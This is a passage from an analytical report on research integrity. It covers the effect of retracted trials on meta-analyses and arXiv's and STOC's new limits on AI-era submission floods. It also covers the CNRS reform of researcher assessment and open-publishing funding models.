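The researchers also looked at the reviews' abstracts, which are all that many busy doctors read. They judged that 68% of the abstracts reported incorrect results because of the retracted studies. But an incorrect number may be only slightly off. Removing the retracted studies would have changed the interpretation in a clinically important way in seven of the 50 reviews (14%).

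A larger study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), found effects of a similar size. The researchers searched for reviews that had pooled data from any of 1,330 retracted clinical trials. They found 847 reviews, containing 3,902 meta-analyses that they could reproduce. They reproduced each original result to make sure they were using the same method, then repeated the calculation without the retracted trials.

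| Change after removing the retracted studies | Graña Possamai and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical significance | 11% | 16.0% |
| Direction of the effect | not given | 8.4% |
| Size of the effect, by about half or more | 19% | 15.7% |

A change of direction means a treatment that seemed to help now seems to harm, or the reverse. The change can be trivial if the effect was already close to zero. Both the direction and the significance changed in 3.9% of the meta-analyses. Some results will also have lost significance just because less data remained, even if the retracted trial agreed with the others. As in the example, retracted trials had more influence where there were fewer trials to pool. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with 10 trials as with 20 or more.

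These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that included a retracted study, not to all medical meta-analyses. Xu and colleagues identified 68 reviews whose conclusions were substantially distorted by retracted trials, and found 157 medical guideline documents that used evidence from those reviews. A guideline can draw on several reviews, so fewer than 157 may contain a recommendation that should change.

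The same study offers good evidence that most citations are not of this kind. Only about a quarter of the retracted trials had been included in a pooled analysis. The researchers checked about 50,000 Google Scholar records of works citing the trials, and only 764, or 1.5%, were reviews that met their criteria for having pooled the data. Other works could depend on a trial in different ways, for example by copying its dose, so 1.5% is a minimum for the share that rely on one, but a list of citing papers is still a poor guide to how many conclusions are at risk.

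### How far the damage travels

Errors could also reach papers that don't cite the retracted article but cite a paper that does. In *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) followed citations up to six steps from retracted articles. They defined harm as how far a paper's citations fell short of the number expected based on other papers in the same journal and field. In the fourth year after publication, the median shortfall was 19% for papers that cited a retracted article directly and 47% for papers six steps away.

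Huang and colleagues conclude that indirect citation does more harm because authors and publishers don't notice it. But an effect that more than doubles as the connection gets weaker probably has another cause. A few papers in any field collect a large share of the citations, so if the expected number is an average, a typical paper will fall short of it even with no link to a retraction. A paper can also lose citations without being wrong. The study is therefore weak evidence that errors spread along the chain. The evidence is better for the first step, from trial to meta-analysis, than for any later step.

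### Whether to retract or correct

Chain retraction has already happened in at least one extreme case. In November 2025, Springer Nature published a book chapter on lung cancer that cited 64 studies with a retraction or an expression of concern. It retracted the chapter two months later. The editors wrote in the notice that the statements these studies supported were no longer reliable and that they had lost confidence in the whole chapter. The authors disagreed with the decision.

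Retracting the chapter seems right if it mainly summarised other people's findings, because little would be left without them. Retracting the hospital team's paper would be excessive, because it needs only one sentence removed. A reader who commented on the Times Higher Education article argued that retraction must depend on how a paper uses the cited work. Another asked whether a correction would be enough for smaller problems.

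According to Pesquisa FAPESP, it is not uncommon for authors to publish a correction of this kind to remove a retracted reference. The second team in the example could publish a new calculation without the invented trial. Readers would then learn that there is no clear evidence for the pill, which is more useful than being told to ignore the whole review.

Authors would also accept corrections more easily. Cabanac acknowledges that many resist retraction because they cited the work in good faith and fear being taken for frauds. He thinks they should put the scientific record before their pride. But their fear is reasonable, because publishers use the word "retraction" both for papers with invented data and for honest papers that relied on those data.

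Few authors act even when told that their article cites retracted work. Huang and colleagues describe a study in which researchers emailed authors about 88 articles that cited retracted papers. Authors replied about 44 of the articles and took corrective action on 11. Some of the others may have decided, correctly, that the reference made no difference, but a reader of an uncorrected article cannot tell whether its author checked.

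Researchers continue to cite retracted papers. BMJ Group's *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on Xu's study, reports that after a retraction, citations fall by only 6.9% a year. At that rate, they take almost ten years to halve. At least half of the later citations still accept the original claims. A check before publication, such as the CNRS's BibCheck, could prevent many of these, but it cannot help when the retraction comes after the citing paper. In the *JAMA Internal Medicine* study, 74% of the reviews had appeared before the retraction.

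For those papers, someone has to monitor the literature and notify the authors. The Publication Plan's *How can we prevent retracted research from polluting the literature?* says no alert system does this, although Huang and colleagues mention one called RetractoBot. Cabanac blames publishers, who sell the articles, and says he knows of none that has a team checking the bibliographies of work it has already published.

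The work is large but not impossible. If a specialist needed half an hour to decide whether a retracted reference matters to a paper, checking all 1.12 million would take 560,000 hours. Moreno cites an estimate that researchers spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020, so the checks would take less than 1% of that time. Publishers could start with meta-analyses that pooled only a few trials, and with the papers that have the most retracted references.

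## Limits, bans and checks at repositories, conferences and journals

Few authors correct a paper after it is published, so repositories, conferences and journals are also trying to keep bad papers from appearing. arXiv introduced four restrictions between October 2025 and October 2026. The first three target particular kinds of paper or author, and the fourth limits how many papers anyone can submit.

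### Surveys, newcomers and unchecked AI text

In October 2025, arXiv stopped taking survey articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. A survey summarises other people's research and a position paper argues for a view, so a chatbot can write a passable version of either from published work, without an experiment. arXiv was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, according to 404 Media, and said language models had made them easy to produce on demand.

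arXiv presented the rule in *Attention Authors*, a post on its blog, as a change in how it moderates. Moderators had previously let in some surveys at their own discretion. Now authors have to send proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject a survey that arrives without it. Ordinary research papers are exempt, though arXiv may extend the rule to other fields, as The Decoder reported. The change saves moderators' time by passing the work to journal and conference reviewers, who are also short of it.

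The second rule, from 21 January 2026, requires people who have never posted in a given section of arXiv to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Previously, they needed only an email address from a university or other research institution. The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the rule as an attempt to stop a rise in fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

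A doctoral student whose supervisor posts on arXiv can easily get an endorsement, but it is much harder for someone at a small university with no contacts in the field. The rule also does not restrict people who have posted before, which is a serious limitation because arXiv attributes much of its growth to more submissions per author. Monthly submissions passed 30,000 for the first time in March 2026, after both rules had taken effect.

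In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. Thomas Dietterich, chair of its computer science section at the time, said a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" of this could not be trusted at all, 404 Media reported. His examples of such evidence were invented references and chatbot remarks left in the text. arXiv still allows authors to use AI.

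CERN Courier (2026) explains how the ban works, based on an interview with arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson. An algorithm flags suspect papers, and readers can report ones it missed. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible. If one member of a five-person team pastes in a chatbot's reference and nobody checks it, arXiv could suspend all five. It makes an exception for people listed as authors without their consent, and it would not suspend a physics collaboration of thousands because one member posted a bad paper.

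Dietterich said that after the year is over, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept any new paper before arXiv will. But Sigurðsson said arXiv would require this "in a number of cases", and that the restriction typically ends after three such papers.

### Whether arXiv can enforce the ban

Reese Richardson, whose research on paper mills and dishonest editors is discussed earlier in this report, supports the aim but doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale. He writes in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that authors probably post thousands of papers with invented references on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv acted on 5,000 papers a year and spent two hours on each, it would need 10,000 staff hours, or about six full-time employees.

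Staff can't leave the judgment to software, because reference checkers often fail to find real works. arXiv could save time by pursuing only some cases, but Richardson warns that authors will have little reason to change if the risk of punishment is too low.

Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills, welcomes the ban and thinks it is aimed mainly at mills, not legitimate authors. It will probably catch more legitimate authors than mills, though, because most papers with invented references have only a few, which suggests carelessness. A mill can also avoid the obvious traces by having someone reread its manuscripts. If it submits them under its customers' names, it loses a customer to a ban but stays in business.

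Nobody has shown yet that the ban makes ordinary authors check their references, though it can still be useful if it does. Rejection rates at arXiv had risen by July 2026, and the number of papers held for closer inspection had risen faster, but worse submissions could also explain both increases. Repeating Zhao's count on papers posted since May would be a better test. Sigurðsson expects any screening tool to be useful only for a short time, because AI changes and users adapt to whatever arXiv does.

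### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month. Boboris explains that there used to be an obvious practical limit to how fast one person could write papers, and that moderators dealt individually with anyone far above it. AI has made that limit hard to determine. 闻乐 gives the example of Raphael Wimmer, a researcher who took 54 seconds with an AI tool to write up an experiment he had never done.

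arXiv calls the new limit a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what a reasonable pace would be. The details follow from its aim of saving moderators' time:

- A rejected paper counts, because a moderator has already spent time on it.
- The two submissions cover all of arXiv, so an author cannot send two papers in artificial intelligence and two more in mathematics.
- A paper that the submitter deletes before arXiv announces it does not count.
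- A paper that moderators hold into the next month does not use up that month's allowance.
- New versions of a posted paper do not count, but after the fifth version authors can post only one a week.
- arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines or for authors with a backlog.

An older limit also still applies, under which nobody can have more than three submissions in progress at once.

Accounts differ on whom arXiv's submission limit applies to. Gault writes that a researcher can submit only two papers a month, and arXiv sometimes describes the limit as two per author. But according to 闻乐, who went through arXiv's FAQ, it applies only to the person who uploads the paper. If a paper has five authors and one submits it, the other four keep their full allowance.

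The limit covers only the submitter, so a professor and the ten students they supervise can upload 22 papers a month between them. If it covered every author, the professor could put their name to only two papers a month from the whole group. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicts in *The arXiv limit* that large collaborations will get around the rule by having different co-authors submit. arXiv seems to accept this, since it advises co-authors to agree on who will upload.

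### Why submissions rose anyway

Times Higher Education reported a record 42,152 submissions for October 2026, up 4.4% from September, in the first month of the limit. The total might have risen further without the limit, but any effect it had was too small to stop the growth.

A limit per person can only remove papers from people who would otherwise exceed it. Suppose 1,000 people submit to a repository in a typical month:

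| Submitters | Papers each | Total without a limit | Total with a limit of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 80 | 2 | 160 | 160 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 40 |
| **1,000** | | **1,160** | **1,100** |

The limit lowers the total by 5%. If submissions grow by 40% a year, as arXiv's recently have, they will return to the old level in less than two months. The reduction will be smaller if the 20 busiest people ask co-authors to upload their extra papers. The 900 people who sent one paper could also each send a second, raising the total to at least 2,000 without breaking the rule. AI makes this more likely, because it helps occasional authors write faster too.

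The limit may do more to change how moderators spend their time. In the example, the 20 people who submitted the most papers accounted for almost 9% of the total before the limit and less than 4% after it. arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026). September's submissions came to about 135 for each of them. Dietterich blames a few authors for taking up much of the moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

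A rejected paper uses up half a month's allowance, so authors also have a reason to send their best work first. Someone who has split one study into three thin papers has to wait until the next month to submit the third, or find a co-author to submit it. October's total is weak evidence of either benefit. Shorter waits, fewer support requests and fewer rejections would be better evidence.

Cutts makes a broader case for slowing down, based on a penpal app that takes hours or days to deliver each letter. The delay led Cutts to write fewer letters and think harder about each one. Scientists may likewise put more work into a paper if they can't post another the next week. The comparison is weaker for research that loses value with time, such as early results during an epidemic.

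Avasthi objects that arXiv has made the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time its volunteers have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. The total still grew in October despite arXiv's limit on individuals, which suggests that this objection is overstated. It is stronger for the few people the limit affects. For example, a mathematician who works alone and proves three good theorems in a month has no co-author to upload the third. Some prolific authors also told Times Higher Education that there are explanations for their output.

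Richardson asks what arXiv is for. Its mission is to share research quickly, without journals' checks, but in fields such as computer science a paper on arXiv now brings its authors some prestige, which gives people a reason to post weak papers. If arXiv responds by judging quality more strictly, a paper there may become more prestigious, and the incentive would grow.

The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, took a much more drastic step in August 2025, when it stopped taking new papers on its general preprint server. It later extended the suspension indefinitely, according to its *Update on the Future of OSF Preprints*. Servers that research communities run on the same platform stayed open. Closing a server keeps out good papers as well as bad ones, and researchers can still post either kind elsewhere.

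### STOC's test of whether authors understand their papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a different problem from most journals. AI can now make progress on important open problems in the field, so a paper may be correct and significant even though its authors don't understand it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives this as a main reason for the conference's experimental 2027 rules. Such an author cannot answer questions after a talk, and meeting to discuss new work is half the purpose of the conference.

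The organisers were also worried about the number of submissions. STOC had received about 800 in each of the two previous years. Submissions had just grown by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and had tripled to 60,000 at the machine learning conference ICLR.

STOC therefore allows each person to appear on at most five submissions. Unlike arXiv's limit, this one covers every author, so a group cannot avoid it by changing who uploads the paper. But it can hurt students. If a professor is already on five submissions, a student's paper with that professor has to wait, go to another conference, or appear without the professor's name. Authors can ask the chair for an exception to any of the rules.

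STOC submissions are no longer anonymous, and the organisers post all of them publicly. Authors must also put each paper on arXiv before the deadline. A weak or unfinished paper can then embarrass its authors even if the conference rejects it. Because the papers are public, reviewers can also give them to a chatbot without breaching confidentiality. However, reviewers who see the names may favour famous authors.

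STOC requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and what was difficult about it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides, but require a human author to give the talk and appear on screen. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn and keep the videos private.

Making a video for every paper adds work that AI does not easily remove. Someone who has generated 20 proofs in a weekend can upload the files in minutes, but would have to learn each proof well enough to present it. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, assuming an average of 25 minutes per video, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if they split the work evenly.

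An author could pass the test by learning a script that a chatbot wrote, because nobody asks questions during a recording. Reviewers may also reject a paper just because the talk is poor, which could hurt nervous speakers and people who are not fluent in English.

Just after the deadline of 2 November 2026, STOC listed 1,665 submissions, more than twice the usual number and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the organisers had expected. Submissions grew faster than at SODA and ITCS. So there is no sign yet that the rules reduced submissions, although there might have been more without them. The videos were not due until 16 November. The number of papers withdrawn because they had no video would be the first direct evidence of that rule's effect.

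STOC's rules for filtering submissions may also have added to arXiv's workload. arXiv's total was 1,789 higher in October than in September, and many of the 1,665 STOC papers had to be on arXiv by 2 November. STOC can't account for the whole increase, because some authors will have posted their papers before October or on 1 or 2 November.

### Screening at publishers

Publishers can afford to employ people for this work, but even Elsevier's 120-person research integrity team can examine only a small share of the manuscripts a large publisher receives. If Elsevier received as many submissions as Springer Nature did in 2025 (3.1 million), each team member would be responsible for about 26,000 a year. The team has to rely on editors, readers and software to identify papers that need checking.

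The size of the team measures effort, but neither it nor the 80% rejection rate that Dumon cited as a guarantee of quality shows how many fraudulent papers Elsevier stops. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 honest manuscripts and accepts 200. A paper mill then sends it 500 fakes, and the editors, who can't tell the difference, accept 100 of them. The journal still rejects 80% of what it receives, but a third of the articles it publishes are fake.

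A more useful figure would be the share of known fakes that a publisher catches. An outside group could measure this by submitting test manuscripts with planted faults, if the publisher agreed in advance.

Sharing information could help publishers counter paper mills that send one manuscript to several journals at once. STM's Integrity Hub has software that compares submissions across publishers, but it may miss copies that a chatbot has reworded.

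Reference checks have better evidence behind them, including the gap in problem references that Grounded AI reports between submissions and published work, and the rejections at *Cyberpsychology*. Unlike AI detectors and most of arXiv's rules, they also let an editor show the author exactly what is wrong.

Sanctions against journals may have reduced the number of papers more than any limit on authors, if Web of Science's removal of journals in 2023 contributed to the fall in output at MDPI and Frontiers. Many employers count only articles in indexed journals, so authors have little reason to pay a journal's fee once the journal is no longer indexed.

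## Changing how researchers are judged and who pays for publishing

If authors avoid journals that employers ignore, employers may also be able to change how much authors publish. The CNRS is trying to do this by no longer counting articles. It expects researchers to publish fewer, better papers once their careers don't depend on the number. This can only work if committees stop counting and researchers believe they have. The effect will also be weak if researchers still need long publication lists for jobs or grants elsewhere.

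The reform is based on the idea, often called Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. CoARA France's *Café CoARA* (2026), an announcement of an online talk on the subject, applied the law to publication and citation counts. Generative AI strengthens the argument. A long publication list was at least evidence of effort when every paper took months to write, but it is much weaker evidence if a chatbot can draft additional papers in an afternoon.

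### When the reform began

The CNRS dates its reform to 2019 in its September 2026 article, but Antoine Petit, its head at the time of the 2025 Open Science Day, dated it to 2021. The CNRS's 2022 interview with Schuhl, *Reforming scientific assessment*, and Rousset's *La réforme de l'évaluation individuelle des chercheurs et des chercheuses au CNRS* (2024) give a more detailed chronology.

| Date | What the CNRS did |
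|---|---|
| July 2018 | Signed the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which opposes judging researchers by the journals they publish in |
| November 2019 | Published an open science roadmap with individual assessment as one of its four pillars |
| 2022 | Told job candidates to present at most ten outputs, and asked its own researchers to describe five kinds of activity |
| 2023 | Redesigned the file on which it assesses its researchers |
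| 2024 | Redesigned the files for recruitment competitions |

The CNRS committed to the policy in 2018 and 2019, but most of the changes to the forms came between 2022 and 2024. Some researchers may have reacted to the announcements, but the new forms can have had little effect on papers published in 2020 or 2021.

### Forty points and ten outputs

Suppose a biologist on the hospital team works for the CNRS and applies for promotion. She divides 40 points among five kinds of activity to show what her work involves. She gives 16 points to advancing science, 8 to training students and sharing knowledge, and 2 to innovation. She gives 10 to management because she ran the laboratory for three years, and 4 to mobility because she moved into sleep research from another field.

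She then chooses up to ten outputs, which can include datasets, software and preprints as well as articles. She picks the team's main article on sleep, the data behind it and the code for the analysis, among others. For each one, she explains why it matters and what she contributed. Everything she cites must be in HAL or another open archive, and she does not have to list her other publications. The section of the National Committee for Scientific Research (CoNRS) that covers her discipline, a panel of about 20 specialists, reads the file and assesses her work.

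If she had split the sleep study into three articles, they would take up three of her ten places, and she would have to explain three times what was new. This removes most of the reward for salami slicing, but writing a lot can still help. If one paper in ten turns out to be important, someone with 60 papers has six important ones to choose from, while someone with 20 has two. The advantage disappears only if writing faster makes each paper less likely to be important.

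*Science ouverte et évaluation individuelle des chercheurs et des chercheuses* (Schuhl, 2026) compares how candidates for promotion and those who succeeded divided their points from 2022 to 2024. The table shows the averages for junior researchers seeking the higher of their two grades and for research directors seeking promotion from second to first class.

| Kind of activity | Junior candidates | Juniors promoted | Director candidates | Directors promoted |
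|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing science | 15.2 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| Training and sharing knowledge | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Innovation and transfer | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Management and shared duties | 7.6 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Mobility | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The promoted directors had given slightly more points to management and slightly fewer to science than the candidates as a whole, which suggests that committees did not penalise people for spending time on other duties. But the points show how candidates divide their work, and the averages would be just as close if committees ignored the points and counted articles as before. It would be more informative to check whether the people promoted still have longer publication lists than those turned down. Schuhl does not make that comparison, though he told the CNRS that the committee's sections are now convinced the new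 system assesses scientists better.

### Who pays for the alternatives to author fees

The CNRS also wants to remove publishers' incentive to accept more papers. Schuhl's slides include extracts from an absurd article about neurosurgeons practising on Saturn, for which a journal asked $1,945. This is an extreme example of what a journal may do for a fee, and it doesn't show how common such journals are. The CNRS supports three alternatives that distribute the cost differently.

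Authors pay nothing to deposit their work in HAL, the French open archive, because academic institutions support it. According to the CNRS, its researchers have used deposits to make nearly 100% of their publications free to read. Ouvrir la science's *Publication of the 2024 French Open Science Monitor* (2025) reports that 67% of France's 160,000 publications from 2023 with a Crossref DOI are free to read.

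However, an archive does not organise peer review. If the biologist deposits an article from a subscription journal in HAL, libraries still pay for the journal that had it reviewed. The deposit lets more people read the article but does not necessarily save anyone money.

Diamond journals organise peer review, and academic institutions cover the costs. Accepting another article brings in no money and adds work, so editors have a financial reason to be selective. But the budget doesn't grow with the number of manuscripts. If submissions double, the institutions have to pay more or the journal has to turn good papers away.

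Under Subscribe-to-Open, a publisher opens a journal to everyone if enough libraries keep paying for their subscriptions. Suppose a journal needs 100 libraries to pay €1,000 each. If 100 renew, anyone can read it, but if only 99 do, it stays behind a paywall. A library may be tempted to cancel, hoping the others will keep paying, but if several do this, those that cancelled lose access.

| Model | Who bears the cost | Does one more article bring the publisher more money? |
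|---|---|---|
| Author pays | The author's institution or funder | Yes |
| HAL | Institutions that support the archive, plus libraries if the journal charges for subscriptions | Not from HAL |
| Diamond | Academic institutions that support the journal | No |
| Subscribe-to-Open | Subscribing libraries | Not directly |

None of this changes the author's incentives. A researcher who needs ten articles to get a job will send ten thin papers to diamond journals as readily as to any others. For this reason, Shawrav (2026) argues in *From interdependent movements to shared action* that people reforming publishing and people reforming assessment have to work together.

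One CoNRS section already links how researchers are judged to how publishing is funded. In the CoNRS's *Periodic evaluation of CNRS researchers*, Section 24's criteria include a preference for non-profit or community journals over "predatory" ones, which take fees and do little real reviewing. This gives authors a reason to avoid bad journals, but it is hard to reconcile with the CNRS's principle that committees should judge results and not where they appeared. If committees start to reward publication in diamond journals, they will again be judging researchers partly by where they publish.

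### Leaving Scopus and Web of Science

The CNRS has also stopped paying for the two databases that employers most often use to count papers and citations. It ended its subscription to Elsevier's Scopus on 1 January 2024 and its access to Clarivate's Web of Science two years later. Leaving Web of Science also ended its access to the Journal Citation Reports, in which Clarivate publishes impact factors. Web of Science cost €1.4 million a year, and Schuhl said the CNRS would spend that money on supporting open science.

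That is only about 0.035% of the CNRS's budget, so independence may matter more than the saving. Yves Citton, a professor of literature and media, warned the 2025 meeting about losing independence, citing music streaming, where a new owner can buy a platform and change its direction for ideological reasons. A research organisation that relies on a company's database to judge its staff runs a similar risk.

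The CNRS now encourages its researchers to use OpenAlex, a free database that began in 2022. OpenAlex's French supporters include the research ministry, the CNRS and Sorbonne University, according to the Observatoire de la Côte d'Azur. The database covers more journals than Web of Science and gives more visibility to those in languages other than English, which matters for historians and sociologists who publish in French.

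OpenAlex's wider coverage also lets in more bad journals. Web of Science can penalize a journal by removing it, as it did in 2023, but OpenAlex can't use this sanction if it aims to include everything. OpenAlex also supplies citation data, so committees can now judge researchers by citation counts for free. Cancelling a Web of Science subscription makes this less convenient for people used to that database, but the practice will end only if the committees decide to stop.

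### Whether French output has stopped growing

Cabanac told the CNRS that since its reform, most countries' annual output has kept growing but France's has not. He said this could mean either that France is falling behind or that it is resisting a rush to publish low-impact work, and he preferred the second explanation. He named no database and gave no figures.

France's decline in the publication rankings began long before the CNRS's new forms, so the forms cannot have caused it. *La position scientifique de la France dans le monde*, by the national evaluation agency Hcéres, shows France dropping from fifth to seventh place by number of publications between 2000 and 2015. By 2018 it was ninth, after India, Italy and South Korea had overtaken it, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Recherche, le déclin continu de la France* (2021). France's share of world publications fell by a quarter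 over the 2010s, and Hcéres puts it at 2.4% for 2017–2022, in 13th place.

A country's share of the world's papers can fall without the country publishing fewer. If world output grows by a third and a country's share falls by a quarter, it publishes the same number of papers. The US government's count of the world's papers grew by half between 2014 and 2023, so French output probably held steady or grew slowly in the 2010s. A halt since 2019 could be the same slowdown continuing.

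Testing Cabanac's claim would require yearly totals for France and similar countries from a single database. The choice of database matters because the world total in Web of Science fell by about 9% between 2021 and 2023, so France can hardly have been the only major country whose output stopped growing in that database.

The CNRS also employs too few people to explain much of a national trend. Hcéres (2023) reports that just over 40% of the French public research workforce is in CNRS joint laboratories, but only 27% of the people in those laboratories are CNRS employees. CNRS staff are therefore about 11% of the workforce. If papers were spread evenly and CNRS staff wrote 20% fewer, French output would fall by about 2%. If everyone in the joint laboratories wrote 20% fewer, it would still fall by only about 8%. However, the reform extends beyond the CNRS. CoARA France lists 69 French signatories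 of the agreement on assessment reform, including 41 universities, and those that have changed their own rules may have added to the effect.

Cabanac's observation has several other possible explanations:

- **Money.** France spends 2.18% of its GDP on research and development, compared with 3.13% in Germany, according to NCSES's *Discovery*. This may help explain why France publishes less than Germany. To explain why growth stopped, though, spending would have to have weakened at about the same time. France is also slightly above the EU average of 2.13%.
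- **Staffing.** Fewer researchers, or researchers with less time, would write fewer papers under any system of assessment. Papers per researcher would be a fairer measure than Cabanac's national totals.
- **Database coverage.** NCSES's *Technical Appendix* shows that the US government's filter against doubtful journals and proceedings removes 13.1% of India's Scopus papers, 7.0% of China's and 2.5% of France's. Some of the growth elsewhere may therefore come from publications that France produces less of. This gives Cabanac some support, but Britain and the United States lose even less than France.
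- **A retreat from certain publishers.** CNRS payments to MDPI rose from about €57,000 in 2017 to €479,000 in 2020 and €556,000 in 2022, according to Rousset. Payments to Frontiers also kept rising. So the CNRS was still paying both companies more each time until at least 2022. French authors may have left later, when both companies shrank worldwide, but they could have done so because of scandals or Web of Science's sanctions and not because of the reform.

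Cabanac may be right that French output has levelled off, but there is little evidence that the CNRS's reform caused it. Comparing CNRS and university researchers in the joint laboratories could help test this, because they often work in the same field and with the same equipment. If only the CNRS staff began to publish less after 2022, the reform would be a much better explanation than money or database coverage.

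### One employer in a worldwide system

The biologist's doctoral student shows why Letellier doubts that one organisation can achieve much. The student will apply to the CNRS and to universities abroad, some of which still count articles. He does not know who will offer him a job, so the safest plan is to publish enough to satisfy whichever employer expects the most articles. The biologist has a permanent post, but may still help split a study into several papers because the student needs them. A reform by one employer should therefore work best on permanent staff who publish mainly with each other.

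To get other employers to change too, the CNRS joined the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) at its launch in December 2022. Rousset lists four core commitments in the coalition's agreement: to recognise different kinds of contributions and careers, to base assessment mainly on qualitative judgment by peers, to abandon inappropriate uses of metrics such as the impact factor and the h-index, and to avoid using rankings of research organisations. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, members submit an action plan within a year of signing and must complete one review of their assessment practices by 2027.

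CoARA grew from 735 signatories in June 2024 to over 970 in September 2026. This is a serious response to Letellier's objection, but three quarters of the signatories are in Europe, so the student could still be judged by old-fashioned counting in much of the world. The agreement also lets organisations choose their own methods and forbids only "inappropriate" uses of metrics, so a university could sign it and still use the h-index to draw up a shortlist.

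It is also unclear how much members use what the coalition produces. OpenAIRE's *Working together for change*, an account of a 2025 meeting in Graz, reports that many chairs of the coalition's working groups worried that others had no clear way to take up their results. The CNRS leads a project that uses text mining to analyse members' action plans. This can show what organisations intend to do, but only data on hiring and promotion would show whether their committees now decide differently.

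The CNRS announced that members would define the coalition's next phase, from 2027 to 2030, at the conference in Paris on 7 and 8 September 2026, but they do not appear to have made any formal decision there. CoARA's *Conference Programme Schedule* (2026) includes a 70-minute panel on a "future vision" for the next phase but no vote. CoARA (2026) reports that more than 130 people exchanged lessons there to "set the stage" for that phase. LaLIST's *Conference : Faire avancer la réforme* (2026) describes the conference as these communities' first in-person meeting and a chance to take stock of progress.

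Members vote on governance at the General Assembly, and 51% of them took part in December 2025, according to CoARA (2025). At the next assembly, on 9 December 2026, they are due to elect a chair and seven other board members from the 36 nominees profiled by CoARA (2026). The nominees include Larivière, who blames overproduction on the way institutions reward researchers.

### Objections to narrative assessment

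A publication count is a crude measure, but candidates can work out their own in advance. In a 2025 report, the Académie des sciences says researchers are asking which concrete criteria their universities and research organisations will use for appointments and promotions. A biologist might know that she has to explain ten outputs, but not how the committee will weigh a dataset against an article.

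She also has to trust the committee's judgment. Someone who writes well or knows a member may do better than an equally good scientist who does not. Peer reviewers often disagree about individual papers, so two panels reading the same ten outputs may well disagree about the researcher who produced them. Counting publications offers some protection against favouritism. A researcher with no influential friends can point to 40 published articles, and a committee that wants to appoint a favourite with five has to justify its choice.

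Schuhl accepts that committees can be arbitrary but argues that the judgment of 20 experts deciding in good conscience is always fairer than the exactness of an Excel file. "Always" is too strong, and he gives no evidence for it. But the spreadsheet is exact only in counting papers, and that count also depends on editors' decisions, the habits of each field and the candidate's willingness to split studies. In the letter accompanying its promotion files, the CNRS calls bibliometric indicators objective but meaningless and often misleading. Experts can correct for these distortions if they have time to read the work carefully.

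Suppose a section receives 100 promotion files and two members read each one, each spending half an hour on each of the ten outputs. That takes 1,000 hours, or 50 hours for each of 20 members. Many of these people are also the reviewers whom journals struggle to recruit. But reading could save time overall if it led researchers to publish less. Under the earlier estimate of 3.6 five-hour reviews per published paper, each paper takes 18 hours of reviewing. The time saved on reviewing would offset the committee's 1,000 hours if the 100 candidates together published 56 fewer papers, or just over half a paper each.

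### How one committee section handles AI

A chatbot can easily write narratives. Polished prose is already a poor guide to the quality of AI-assisted papers, and a candidate who asks a chatbot to explain why ten articles matter will probably get ten convincing explanations.

In the November 2026 *Note on the use of generative AI models*, the members of Section 2 of the National Committee (CoNRS) commit never to use generative AI in their committee work, even to summarise an application or write a report. The motion passed unanimously and covers Emmy, the AI tool that the CNRS provides. The members also warn that AI tools may not keep documents confidential, and they consider it unacceptable to give such tools a colleague's documents without explicit consent. Candidates have to trust the members to keep this promise, but there is little point in writing a narrative for experts if they leave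 the reading to software.

The section will "neither penalize nor encourage" candidates' use of AI, but it asks them to write a paragraph on how they use it in their research, or to state that they do not. They also add a short statement for each output they have selected. The amount of detail depends on how important AI was to the work. Candidates who used it to generate data, interpret results or find original arguments for a proof should explain this in detail, but a simple declaration is enough for translation, illustrations or even the first draft of a paper. Candidates should also declare any use of AI in preparing the application.

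These rules are more practical than Pique's request for "the greatest detail" in every case, because they focus on uses that affect the scientific content. Candidates may still hesitate to disclose their AI use honestly, as many authors seem to hesitate with journals. The section promises not to penalise AI use, but it also wants the information to help it compare candidates fairly. Someone who admits that AI found the key idea of a proof could reasonably expect less credit for it.

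Section 2 also notes that AI has increased the number of publications, and says this strengthens the case for evaluating only a few of them. This is a better argument for the reform than Cabanac's because it doesn't depend on whether French researchers now publish less. If papers are becoming easier to produce, a committee learns less from counting them, whether or not the total rises.

For candidates to junior research posts, the section now gives more weight to scientific autonomy, the ability to develop and pass on one's own ideas. It expects them to make a significant effort to present their results clearly and explain why their problems matter. But a chatbot can help with all of this, even if the candidate doesn't fully understand the work. The section also considers supervision experience and service to the scientific community, which are harder to generate with a chatbot. Asking a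 candidate in person why a proof works, or what she would have done if the experiment had failed, would test her understanding more directly.
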